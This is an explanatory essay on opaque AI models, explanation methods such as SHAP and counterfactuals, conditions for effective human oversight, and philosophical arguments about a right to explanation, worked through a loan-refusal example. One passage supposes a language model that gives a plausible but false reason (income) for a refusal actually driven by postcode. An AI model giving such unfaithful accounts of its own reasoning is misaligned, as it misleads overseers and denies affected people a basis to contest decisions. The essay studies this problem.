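# Trustworthy explanations and the oversight of opaque AI models

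## Opaque models, explanations and the people who oversee them

An AI model is opaque if people cannot trace its individual outputs to reasons they understand, even when they can inspect every number inside it. Large neural networks are opaque, as are many of the models that score loan applications or flag suspicious medical scans. An explanation is an account, written for a person, of why a model produced a particular output. Researchers in the field of explainable AI have built many methods for producing explanations.

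Much of the interest in these methods comes from the argument that people who use opaque models, or are affected by their decisions, need explanations they can rely on. Without them, the argument goes, nobody can tell a malfunction from a correct but surprising result, and people harmed by a bad decision have no basis for challenging it. Human oversight, which European law now requires for high-risk systems, would then be a formality. The argument combines several claims that could be true or false independently of one another.

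### Why the models are opaque

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that engineers choose the procedure that trains a model but do not write the rules it learns. Training starts with a network of numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The result is a very long list of numbers and a recipe for multiplying and adding them.

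A model can be opaque even when its parameters are public. Anyone can download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but reading them at one per second, without sleeping, would take a person about 89,000 years. An engineer can print any intermediate value in the computation, yet no one can follow the computation itself. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this condition epistemic opacity when he wrote about computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) restates the idea as a computation having more steps that matter than a human can follow.

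A long calculation can still be intelligible if each step stands for something people have a word for, as each line does in a thousand-line tax return. The steps inside a neural network often do not stand for anything people can name. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses an observation by Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado that opaque representations "have features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", which led the two to ask whether some of these representations are permanently unknowable. Networks also spread a single representation over many units, so there may be no one place to look for it.

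Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks, have found small circuits inside language models that, for instance, complete repeated patterns or identify which of two people a sentence refers to. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that most of the detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. There is a large gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and explaining how a current leading model plans or deceives, and Barez and colleagues warn that it could widen as models grow.

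Opacity in this sense differs from two more ordinary complaints about algorithms. In their law review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish it from secrecy, where a firm withholds how its model works, and from lack of expertise, where the firm discloses the code but the reader cannot program. Disclosure solves the first problem and training solves the second, but neither helps with what they call inscrutability, where the rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that anyone would struggle to understand them.

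Their practical test for it is whether a person can work out the model's outputs from its inputs in their head. Four mathematical properties determine how hard that is.

- In a linear model, each extra unit of an input moves the output by the same amount.
- In a monotonic model, more of an input always pushes the output in the same direction.
- In a continuous model, small changes in the input never produce sudden jumps.
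- The dimensionality of a model is the number of inputs it takes, and people lose track of the interactions as that number rises.

A lender's model may fail all of these tests even if everyone understands its inputs. Selbst and Barocas note that credit models usually use features that experts have defined by hand, such as length of employment, so they seldom involve concepts that have no name. Credit models are hard to follow because of how they combine these features.

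A person who could follow how a model reaches its outputs might still not know why training produced that model rather than another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls difficulty understanding the outputs prediction opacity and difficulty understanding the result of training learning opacity, and observes that full access to the learning mechanism does not remove the latter. Someone questioning a single decision runs into prediction opacity first, while learning opacity matters more to those who have to judge whether a model should be used at all.

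### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Suppose Dana applies for a bank loan. The bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.45. Dana scores 0.30, so the bank turns her down.

The overseer, here a loan officer, has the job of checking the model's outputs and the power to intervene. The officer can override the model's recommendation and lend to Dana anyway. An explanation is useful if it helps the officer decide, in the few minutes available, whether 0.30 is a mistake. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put people in roughly this position in the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the marks that a language model had assigned to 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried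 to check each answer individually, and found this ineffective and frustrating. When asked what would help, they wanted, among other things, insight into the system's capabilities and its decision process. This is good evidence of what overseers ask for, but the workshops did not set out to measure whether having it helps them catch more errors.

Dana is the decision subject, the person whom the decision is about. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts builders, who ask whether the system is working as intended, with decision subjects, who ask whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. Dana's two questions call for different information. If she wants to contest the decision, she must show that it was wrong and get it reversed, so she needs to know how the bank reached it, as Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. If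 she wants recourse, she accepts the decision and looks for a change in her own circumstances that will get her a better one. An explanation such as "earn more" helps her seek recourse but is close to useless for contesting the decision.

An auditor examines the model over many cases and may never look at Dana's. Auditors can be regulators, hired specialists or a bank's own compliance staff. They ask whether the model discriminates or whether its accuracy has fallen since last year, and they can often answer from records of inputs and outputs. Ordinary users sometimes audit models too. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' record of a 2025 research seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University describes users who investigate and document algorithmic failures on their own initiative, including harms that expert audits miss.

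One person can hold more than one of these roles. A loan officer who overrides the model for Dana is acting as an overseer. If the officer then reports that the model keeps underrating people with seasonal jobs, they have also started an audit.

### Three kinds of explanation

A few models are simple enough that people can understand them directly. If the bank used a scorecard with six lines, the officer could see from it how Dana's score was calculated. For an opaque model, someone has to either compute a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact, or prompt the model to generate an explanation.

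**Feature attribution** assigns each input a share of the output. One common method, LIME, makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the output moves, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among partners who contribute unequally and whose contributions depend on who else has joined. SHAP treats the inputs as the partners and the model's output as the proceeds. The share of input $i$ is

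$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ runs over every group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average estimate when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is the difference that learning $i$ makes to someone who already knows $S$. The fraction in front is a weight, and it has a simple meaning: imagine revealing the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and average the difference that $i$ makes over all the orders.

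Suppose the bank's model has two inputs, income and debt. The average estimate of repayment is 0.50 when neither is known. It is 0.40 when only Dana's income is known, 0.55 when only her debt is known, and 0.30 when both are known. The two inputs can be added in two orders, income first or debt first.

| Order of revealing | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 |
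| Debt, then income | 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25 | 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.025 |

Income therefore gets −0.175 and debt −0.025. These shares add up to −0.20, the difference between Dana's estimate of 0.30 and the average of 0.50. The shares always add up to this difference, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

A share can also hide opposing effects. Dana's debt counts in her favour (+0.05) when it is the only thing known, perhaps because she owes less than most applicants, and against her (−0.10) once her income is known, perhaps because she owes a lot for someone who earns so little. These average to a share of only −0.025. Exact shares are also hard to compute for models with many inputs. The formula runs over every subset of the inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets, so software usually has to approximate or exploit the structure of a particular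 type of model.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, Dana might be told that the bank would have approved her loan if her income had been $41,000 instead of $32,000, with the same debt. A program finds such a statement by trying altered versions of her application, usually looking for a small change, until one crosses the 0.45 line. Anyone with access to the model can verify the result by entering the altered application. Many such statements are normally true, and somebody has to choose which one Dana sees. Paying off $6,000 of debt might also have been enough, even though debt had a tiny share in the attribution. Both can be correct because the attribution compares Dana with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with a slightly altered version of herself.

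**Self-explanation** is available only from language models. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model, gives it Dana's file, and asks for a decision with reasons. The model returns a refusal and a paragraph stating that her income is low relative to the repayments. The paragraph is fluent and costs almost nothing to produce, and Dana or the officer can ask follow-up questions. However, the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the refusal.

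### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model produce the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that a stated rationale may sound plausible without matching the model's internal computation.

Suppose the bank's language model turned Dana down because of her postcode, but its paragraph cites her income. The loan officer knows that low income predicts default, finds the paragraph sensible, and closes the file. The explanation has done harm, because a refusal without one might have left the officer curious. A faithful explanation can also fail if the officer can't make sense of it. Selbst and Barocas call a model nonintuitive when its rules are clear but nobody can give a sensible account of why they should hold. They quote the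 legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers using the fruit people eat at breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them. A loan officer given a true explanation like this would not know whether it revealed a fault in the model or a real pattern that nobody had noticed.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every usable explanation leaves out some of the model's computation. One popular shortcut is to train a simple substitute model to imitate the opaque one and then explain the substitute. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) cautions that the two work differently inside, so the substitute can be a highly unreliable guide to the original. The review also grants that no good explanation is faithful to every aspect of a system.

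*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, is more pessimistic. It argues that explanations designed for human understanding often obscure the true mechanism, while faithful accounts stay beyond human grasp. If this were always true, no explanation could be both faithful and usable, but that seems too strong as a general rule. Dana's counterfactual is one sentence long, she can understand it, and it is true of the model. It is also very narrow, and doesn't explain why the model treats $41,000 so differently from $32,000. For the largest models, the paper may well be right about any more ambitious explanation.

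### What effective oversight requires

Even a perfect explanation may not make an overseer effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They hold that an overseer is effective at this if and only if four conditions are met.

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does a loan officer whose overrides the bank ignores.
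- **Epistemic access.** The overseer has sufficient knowledge of the situation, which includes knowing that a risk is present and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can defeat this, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. An official who uses the override button to mark down applicants of a particular race has power, knowledge and self-control, and is still no safeguard.

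The definitions are deliberately loose because how much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and effectiveness comes in degrees. On the account of responsibility that Sterz and colleagues adopt, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. So if a bank asks a loan officer to check a score that the officer lacks the knowledge to judge, it cannot fairly blame the officer for missing errors.

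Explanations bear on the second condition, epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues say explainability measures could "arguably" improve. Their overview of what helps and hinders oversight lists the understandability of the system as one of eleven factors that usually improve oversight, along with others such as training, expertise in the subject and a well-designed job. Some of the factors can either help or hinder oversight. For example, an overseer who has to justify each override in writing may pay closer attention, or may stop overriding.

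The most recent attempt at a common framework is similarly cautious. It grew out of a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, in the summer of 2025. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds if harms become less likely or less severe. The definition does not mention explanation, but the framework lists explainability, along with transparency and the communication of uncertainty, among the things that "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight.

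Gaube and colleagues hedge because they treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. An explanation is one possible cue. Others are a confidence estimate, a breach of a known rule of the field, an unusual run of outputs, or a mismatch with an outside benchmark. They also cite research on the limited effectiveness of explanations, which do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

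### The argument in premises

The case for explanations can now be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Oversight requires telling when the model is wrong.
2. The output alone does not show this.
3. A faithful, usable explanation does show it.
4. Nothing else shows it as well.
5. Therefore, effective oversight of an opaque model requires faithful, usable explanations.

Evidence against one of these premises is not necessarily evidence against the others. If a laboratory test shows that an attribution method misdescribes a model, this weakens the claim that explanations expose errors, but not the claim that overseers need to find them. If people in an experiment ignore accurate explanations, this is evidence against the explanations' usability, but not against their faithfulness to the model.

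Few people dispute that oversight requires telling when the model is wrong, which is close to a restatement of epistemic access. But "when" can mean in which individual cases or for which kinds of cases. An auditor who learns that the bank's model underrates seasonal workers can have the bank stop using it for them, without knowing which individual refusals were mistakes.

How much a person can tell from the output alone depends on the task. The participants who checked the AI's marking had a sample solution, and a radiologist can look at the scan. A loan score is harder to check, because Dana's 0.30 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Since the bank refused her, it will never find out whether she would have repaid.

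The argument depends most on the premise that a faithful, usable explanation exposes errors. For that to happen, the explanation has to describe the model correctly, a busy person has to understand it, and that person has to recognise a bad reason. Selbst and Barocas question the last step. They argue that explanations are "necessary but not sufficient" for the goals of law and policy, because people usually rely on intuition to judge a model's rules once these have been described, and intuition fails when the patterns are strange. They propose documenting how developers built the model and what they considered, which would explain the development process rather than the model's rules.

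According to the fourth premise, nothing else works *as well* as explanations. This would make explanations the best tool for the job and leave an overseer without them worse off. But the conclusion that oversight cannot work without explanations requires that no alternative be good enough. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique that already casts doubt on this stronger claim. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. A set with one member goes through automatically, and a larger one goes to a human, who picks from it. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set made more accurate decisions without being given any explanation of the model.

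## The philosophical case for requiring explanations, and the case against

Philosophers who oppose a requirement to explain AI outputs mostly accept that explanations can be useful, but deny that anyone needs one before trusting a model that has proved accurate. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, likens their reasoning to the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that a procedure can be just even if it sometimes goes wrong, provided it leads to the right outcome often enough. Criminal courts, the usual example, convict some innocent people, but a verdict is still justified if the court followed a procedure that usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. By the same reasoning, a bank or hospital should use whichever model makes the fewest mistakes, and it matters much less whether anyone can understand it.

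### Trusting a model on its record

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. People expect experts to explain their recommendations, and a structural engineer can, because engineers know what makes bridges stand or fall. London says much of medicine is not like engineering. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium for half a century to steady patients' moods without being sure why it works. Confidence in a theory has also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the disease less likely to return, until a series of trials refuted the theory. In such a field, London argues, careful testing is a better guide than a persuasive account of causes. A hospital that chooses the less accurate of two models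 because its staff can understand it will miss more diseases and order more needless tests.

The hospital faces this choice only if accuracy and understanding conflict. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between the two. But Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that for images and free text, a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be very hard to find, and sometimes may not exist. So London's argument is stronger for a model that reads scans than for one that scores loans from a dozen well-understood inputs.

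The comparison with drugs has limits too. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas a model's accuracy depends on the cases it is given. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes an imagined toxic factory that raises the rate of severe cancer in one postcode. A model correctly learns to read doubtful scans from that postcode as serious. Five years later the factory closes, and the model begins to recommend operations that nobody needs. The mistake is hard to notice, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the mistake. A doctor who knew that the model relied on postcodes might also have thought of the factory, but the example supports repeated testing at least as much as explanation. London himself wanted hospitals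 to keep auditing models after adopting them.

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who call for "interpretability" mistake one possible solution for the problem. They want to understand a model for some further purpose, and there may be other ways to achieve it. Buijsman describes three purposes that Krishnan considers.

- **Justification.** A loan officer needs grounds for believing that Dana's score of 0.30 is right. Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable enough. People trust thermometers on this basis, and most could not say how one works.
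- **Non-discrimination.** A bank can compare outcomes across groups, and use established techniques to correct disparities, without opening the model.
- **Reconciliation.** Sometimes the officer's judgement and the model's output disagree. Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the model considered. If Dana has just signed a contract for a better job and the model had no access to that fact, the officer has a reason to override it.

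The reply on discrimination is persuasive for groups, but Dana cannot learn from a comparison of refusal rates whether her own refusal was a mistake. The reply on reconciliation covers only cases where the officer has information the model lacks, so it gives no guidance when the two reach different conclusions from the same file.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add the argument that explanations cannot provide the trust people want from them.

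1. To make an opaque model trustworthy, somebody builds a second program that displays how the model works, perhaps as a heat map or a decision tree.
2. The user finds the display appealing, but nothing in it shows that it describes the model correctly. The second program may ignore variables that matter.
3. The second program is itself opaque, so the user would need a further explanation to trust it, and the same question would arise again.
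4. Grounds for trusting the model must therefore come from evidence that it is reliable.

Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a model is reliable. Developers can check the model against known solutions and experimental data, test whether a result holds up when the assumptions behind it change, look at how often similar systems have succeeded or failed, and ask experts. If a model that calculates chemotherapy doses passes these tests, medical staff are justified in believing that its next dose is correct, although none of them can say how the model arrived at it. Durán and Jongsma call this view computational reliabilism. It requires more than a high test score. Buijsman gives the example of a model that rates criminality from photographs of faces. Such a model would not count as reliable even if it did well on a technical test, because experts know that the shape of a face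 is not a reliable sign of criminality.

The regress in the first three steps is a good reason to be careful with post-hoc explanations, but it does not rule them out. Nobody has to trust the program that produced Dana's counterfactual, because the bank can check the result directly. By Durán and Jongsma's own reasoning, if a good record can justify trust in an opaque model, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method. Testing can determine whether any method has such a record.

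Durán and Jongsma also accept that a justified belief does not settle what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors will give antibiotics at once, and others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues similarly distinguish epistemic from moral justification, and suggest that the usual complaints about inscrutable models may be misplaced.

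Véliz and colleagues reply that the line is often blurred. A model that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain an extra month of life is worth. If the doctor and patient cannot see the basis of the recommendation, they may not realise there is a judgement to discuss. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that physicians should at least be able to assess whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure in question. This is possible when the physician can make the diagnosis independently, but much harder when the model detects something that no physician can.

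### When an accurate model leads to worse decisions

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes should want explanations. In high-risk settings a model seldom decides alone, so its accuracy can differ from that of the final decision.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart they can be. Suppose each decision is a choice between two options, and the model is right in a share $a$ of cases. The officer follows it in a share $f$ of the cases where it is right, and overrides it in a share $c$ of the cases where it is wrong. The share of final decisions that are right is

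$$af + (1-a)c$$

If the model is right 90% of the time ($a = 0.9$), and the officer follows 80% of its correct outputs ($f = 0.8$) and catches half its errors ($c = 0.5$), the officer is right 77% of the time (0.72 + 0.05), which is worse than the model alone. To improve on the model, the officer must correct more errors than they introduce by overriding correct outputs, so $(1-a)c$ must exceed $a(1-f)$. In 100 applications, this officer catches five of the ten errors, so they can override at most four of the 90 correct outputs and still do better than the model. An explanation helps only if it makes the officer more selective about which outputs to override.

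Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored a model that was more accurate than they were, and others in which they relied on a good model so heavily that they stopped checking it. These findings are a serious problem for anyone who judges a system by the model's test score. They are less of a problem for London, who wanted trials that compare a model with standard care and measure what happens to patients, because such trials test the doctor and the model together.

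By the same arithmetic, if officers do more harm than good, a bank that cares only about outcomes could remove them instead of giving them better explanations, a remedy Buijsman would not welcome. The case for better explanations therefore depends on a further reason to keep a person involved, such as a legal requirement for oversight.

Buijsman's other argument is that explanations help people contest mistaken decisions. Dana might accept all the facts in her file and still object to how the model used them. She cannot rebut reasoning she has not seen, so Buijsman sees no good alternative to an explanation here. He considers a scheme by the computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, in which people propose a different decision rule and test it against the system's. He doubts that it would work well for an opaque model, because nobody knows exactly what separates the cases the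 model approves from those it rejects. Finding another model that would have approved Dana does not show that the other model is better.

The same applies to the engineers who have to prevent the next mistake. Some faults are obvious from the outputs. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess that the moon's shape and colour were to blame. Buijsman expects subtler faults to be harder to diagnose without an explanation. He also admits that the hope of targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers can often do little besides retrain the model on different data.

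### The concession about current methods

Buijsman concedes that, in experiments, people's decisions improve little or not at all when they see feature attributions or counterfactuals along with a model's outputs. He answers that these explanations also fail to improve people's understanding, as measured by whether they can predict what the model will do with new inputs. He concludes that the experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if people did understand the model.

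This reading is fair, and it can be tested. An explanation that improves people's predictions of the model should also help them catch its errors. Without an independent measure of understanding, Buijsman could dismiss every disappointing result as a case where the explanation had not worked.

But the reply turns an argument for today's explanations into an argument for better ones. The bank's loan officer cannot use an explanation that nobody has yet produced, and Buijsman writes that proper explanations for AI systems are not yet available.

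Some evidence supports him. In a few studies, explanations designed for a particular task made answers easier to check and reduced overreliance, and in another, people solving puzzles with a chatbot relied on it less when it gave reasons. It is unclear how much these results support *faithful* explanations. A person can check a worked solution to a puzzle line by line, and a sound solution is useful whether or not it describes how the chatbot found the answer, but loan decisions don't come with solutions that can be checked this way.

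Buijsman also appeals to ordinary practice, which seems the weakest part of his case. He argues that since people make the effort to give reasons when the stakes are high, doing so has probably improved their decisions. That may be true, but people also give reasons to persuade others or to protect themselves, and neither requires the reasons to be accurate.

In the end he does not defend a strict requirement. He accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against using it instead of a less accurate process that people can explain. He would prefer to use models in a way that keeps their output separate from the final decision, so that a person can explain the decision without referring to the model.

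### Explanation as something owed to people

Other philosophers think that people are owed explanations even if giving them improves no outcomes. The most detailed argument is in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). One of its examples is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used its scores in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

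Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers are free to do, and sets three conditions for a right to exist. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. And the burdens it imposes must be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

The interest in this case is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests to those who make the rules, plan their lives around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of them. He does not know the charge against him or the rules of the court, so he could not have obeyed the law on purpose and cannot now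 prove that he did.

A critic might say that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. Vredenburgh thinks most people with the same evidence but no lawyer for a father would have done nothing, because they would not have known why the test mattered or whether using it was objectionable.

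Her proposal is more modest than the title suggests. Decision-makers owe people the relevant rules and the main reasons for them. People also need to know what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. She explicitly distinguishes this from the causal history of a particular decision. Dana would learn what the bank looks for and why, but not necessarily what produced her 0.30.

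Vredenburgh limits the right in this way to keep its cost down. A simple explanation may leave out too much to be useful, while an accurate one may be too complicated for non-experts. Tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive for institutions. High-level descriptions of the rules are cheaper, and she proposes that experts help people use them free of charge. One of her examples is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. People told about that rule can see why it would wrongly accuse seasonal workers.

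But the Australian rule was simple arithmetic, and a neural network has no such rule to read out. For complex models, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking that its outputs match. She also says that an explanation must be true, because a false one is useless or harmful, so her argument depends on how well the simple model matches the original. Babic and colleagues explain why a close match is difficult by comparing the simple model to a straight line, which can touch a curve at one point but cannot stay close to the curve everywhere.

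Seth Lazar bases the duty to explain on the conditions for legitimate power. In Buijsman's summary, AI systems create new power relations and intensify old ones, and such power must meet democratic standards even when it is used for the common good. MINT's summary, *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, describes a publicity requirement, under which people generally must be able to know how they are governed and to challenge it. A benevolent system that nobody could understand would not meet this requirement. The whole public has a claim to this knowledge, including people whom the system has never refused anything.

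Bram Vaassen's argument, which Buijsman also reports, is that personal autonomy depends on explanations, because people need them to shape their lives according to their own goals. If Dana does not know what lenders reward, she cannot decide sensibly whether to pay off her debts, look for a better job or give up on buying a house. Even if the bank's decisions about her were always correct, she would have less control over her life than someone who knew the rules.

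Durán and Jongsma doubt that opacity is what threatens autonomy in medicine. They think a patient loses control when a system offers only one treatment, and that the remedy is to offer several, with their risks and side effects, and discuss them. This works for choices that the patient makes, but it does not help Dana, because a bank does not offer her a ranked list of decisions to pick from.

### The double-standard objection and other replies

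If a loan officer had turned Dana down without using a computer, she might not have learned the real reason either. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold AI to a double standard. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli's group rejects the assumptions that AI should be more transparent than human decision-makers have to be and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. A doctor, for example, may sincerely explain a decision afterwards and still be wrong about what led to it.

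The objection applies to people who demand from models what they do not demand from officials. It does not apply to Vredenburgh, because the right to explanation she defends covers any powerful institution, whether or not it uses algorithms. She notes that government guidance in the United Kingdom already asks employers for clear rules and for records of the reasons behind disciplinary action. She suggests that algorithms could face a stricter standard than people because tools for explaining them are cheap, but this argument depends on the tools giving true explanations.

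Buijsman responds that human explanations, however imperfect, give other people something to judge. If a loan officer tells Dana that her income is too low, she can point to a neighbour who earned less and got a loan. This is a good argument for requiring decision-makers to state their reasons, but a stated reason can be useful in this way even if it is not the true cause of the decision. The argument therefore does not establish that explanations have to be faithful.

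Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe two further lines of criticism, one of which is about institutions. Critics such as Taylor (2024) argue that a right to explanation demands more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice normally provide. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg distinguish several versions of the right and conclude that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is none. They reject, among others, a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason, the idea that citizens are owed justifications they can all accept. According to MINT, they still think explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but regard a general right as often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

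The other criticism is that the available explanations do not serve their purpose. Taylor warns that they may miss what made the difference to a decision. Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that interpreting them correctly takes a combination of statistical literacy and subject expertise that ordinary people cannot be expected to have. Vredenburgh's free experts would help with this if someone funded them. Huang and Grote think that counterfactual explanations escape part of the criticism, since children develop counterfactual reasoning between the ages of five and twelve. They are much less confident that these explanations give people enough information to get a decision revoked.

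Cordasco and Véliz (2026) accept that self-advocacy matters but deny that it can support a general right to an explanation by itself. An explanation that helps people defend themselves has to be true and open to checking by others. They argue that these two demands conflict with the accuracy of the decision in open-ended cases, where nobody can fully state the criteria in advance. An experienced editor choosing among manuscripts, for example, might have to ignore good judgements that are hard to put into words. Requiring full explanations would then make decisions worse, whether a human or an AI makes them. They hold that legality, fairness or trust can still justify a duty to explain in particular settings.

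### A justification in place of an explanation

Babic and colleagues agree that Dana is owed something, but say that it is a justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeals court normally reviews whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without investigating what went on in the judge's mind. In their view, post-hoc explanations are supposed to give a model's motivating reasons but don't, whereas people can give normative reasons for a decision without knowing how the model works.

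They apply this to kidney allocation. Suppose 50 young, healthy Black patients and 50 older white patients in poor health are waiting for transplants, and a model puts all the white patients first. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57. To justify the ordering, the hospital would have to defend it by considerations such as need, likely benefit and equal treatment. Explaining how the model computed Tom's position would not be enough. Understanding a system can even reduce trust in it, for example if a perfectly transparent system penalised patients for driving red sports cars.

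The kidney example works because anyone who knows the patients' ages and health can see from the list that something is wrong. Dana's case is different. The bank can reasonably justify its policy by saying that it lends to people who are likely to repay, but that doesn't show that her score reflects her ability to repay rather than her postcode. The bank would have to check the model to know that, and if it doesn't, its justification may be false in her case. The comparison with the appeals court has a similar limit, since a trial judge's written reasons are supposed to connect the law to the facts of the individual case.

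Whether a faithful explanation is necessary therefore depends on what someone wants to do with it.

| Purpose | Advocates | What would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a model is fit for use | Durán and Jongsma, Krishnan | Tests and a record of past performance |
| Having a say in the rules | Vredenburgh, Lazar | The system's goals, criteria and performance, with the reasons for them |
| Planning for a better decision | Vredenburgh, Vaassen | True statements about what would change the outcome |
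| Catching an error in one output | Buijsman | A faithful explanation, or another way to check the answer |
| Disputing the reasoning behind one decision | Buijsman | A faithful explanation, or reasons from a person who decided independently |

The first two purposes concern the system as a whole. Huang and Grote point out that experts have to do most of this work, because ordinary people cannot test a model's reliability themselves. Developers can publish the results in a model card, a short document describing the model's performance and the value judgements that went into it. Buijsman thinks such information gives people a good basis for protesting against a system, but leaves them with little to say about an individual decision.

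To be useful for planning, an explanation must be faithful to the model in a narrow sense. Vredenburgh proposes advice about what makes borrowers repay, but this helps Dana only if the model gives weight to the same factors. If it weighs her postcode heavily, she could become an excellent borrower and still be refused. A correct counterfactual would be more useful to her, even if it revealed nothing else about the model.

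The case for faithful explanations is strongest when someone has to judge one output and has no other way to check it. How often this happens, whether existing methods help when it does, and how much they reduce accuracy are questions of fact. Cordasco and Véliz argue that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable in open-ended decisions, while the studies Buijsman cites found no clear general trade-off. London and Lazar might disagree about whether a hospital should accept missing two more cancers in every thousand patients in order to explain every decision, but they would first need to know how many more, if any, it would miss.

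## What European and American law requires an explanation to do

Legislators and judges have already given some people a right to an explanation, whether or not philosophers agree that they should have one. The rules are most detailed for credit, so the bank's refusal to give Dana credit is a useful test of them. What she could demand depends on where she lives, how heavily the bank relied on the model, and who built the model. The law sets what companies have to provide, but it takes experiments and records of real cases to show whether an explanation helps anyone spot a mistake.

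### Automated decisions under European data protection law

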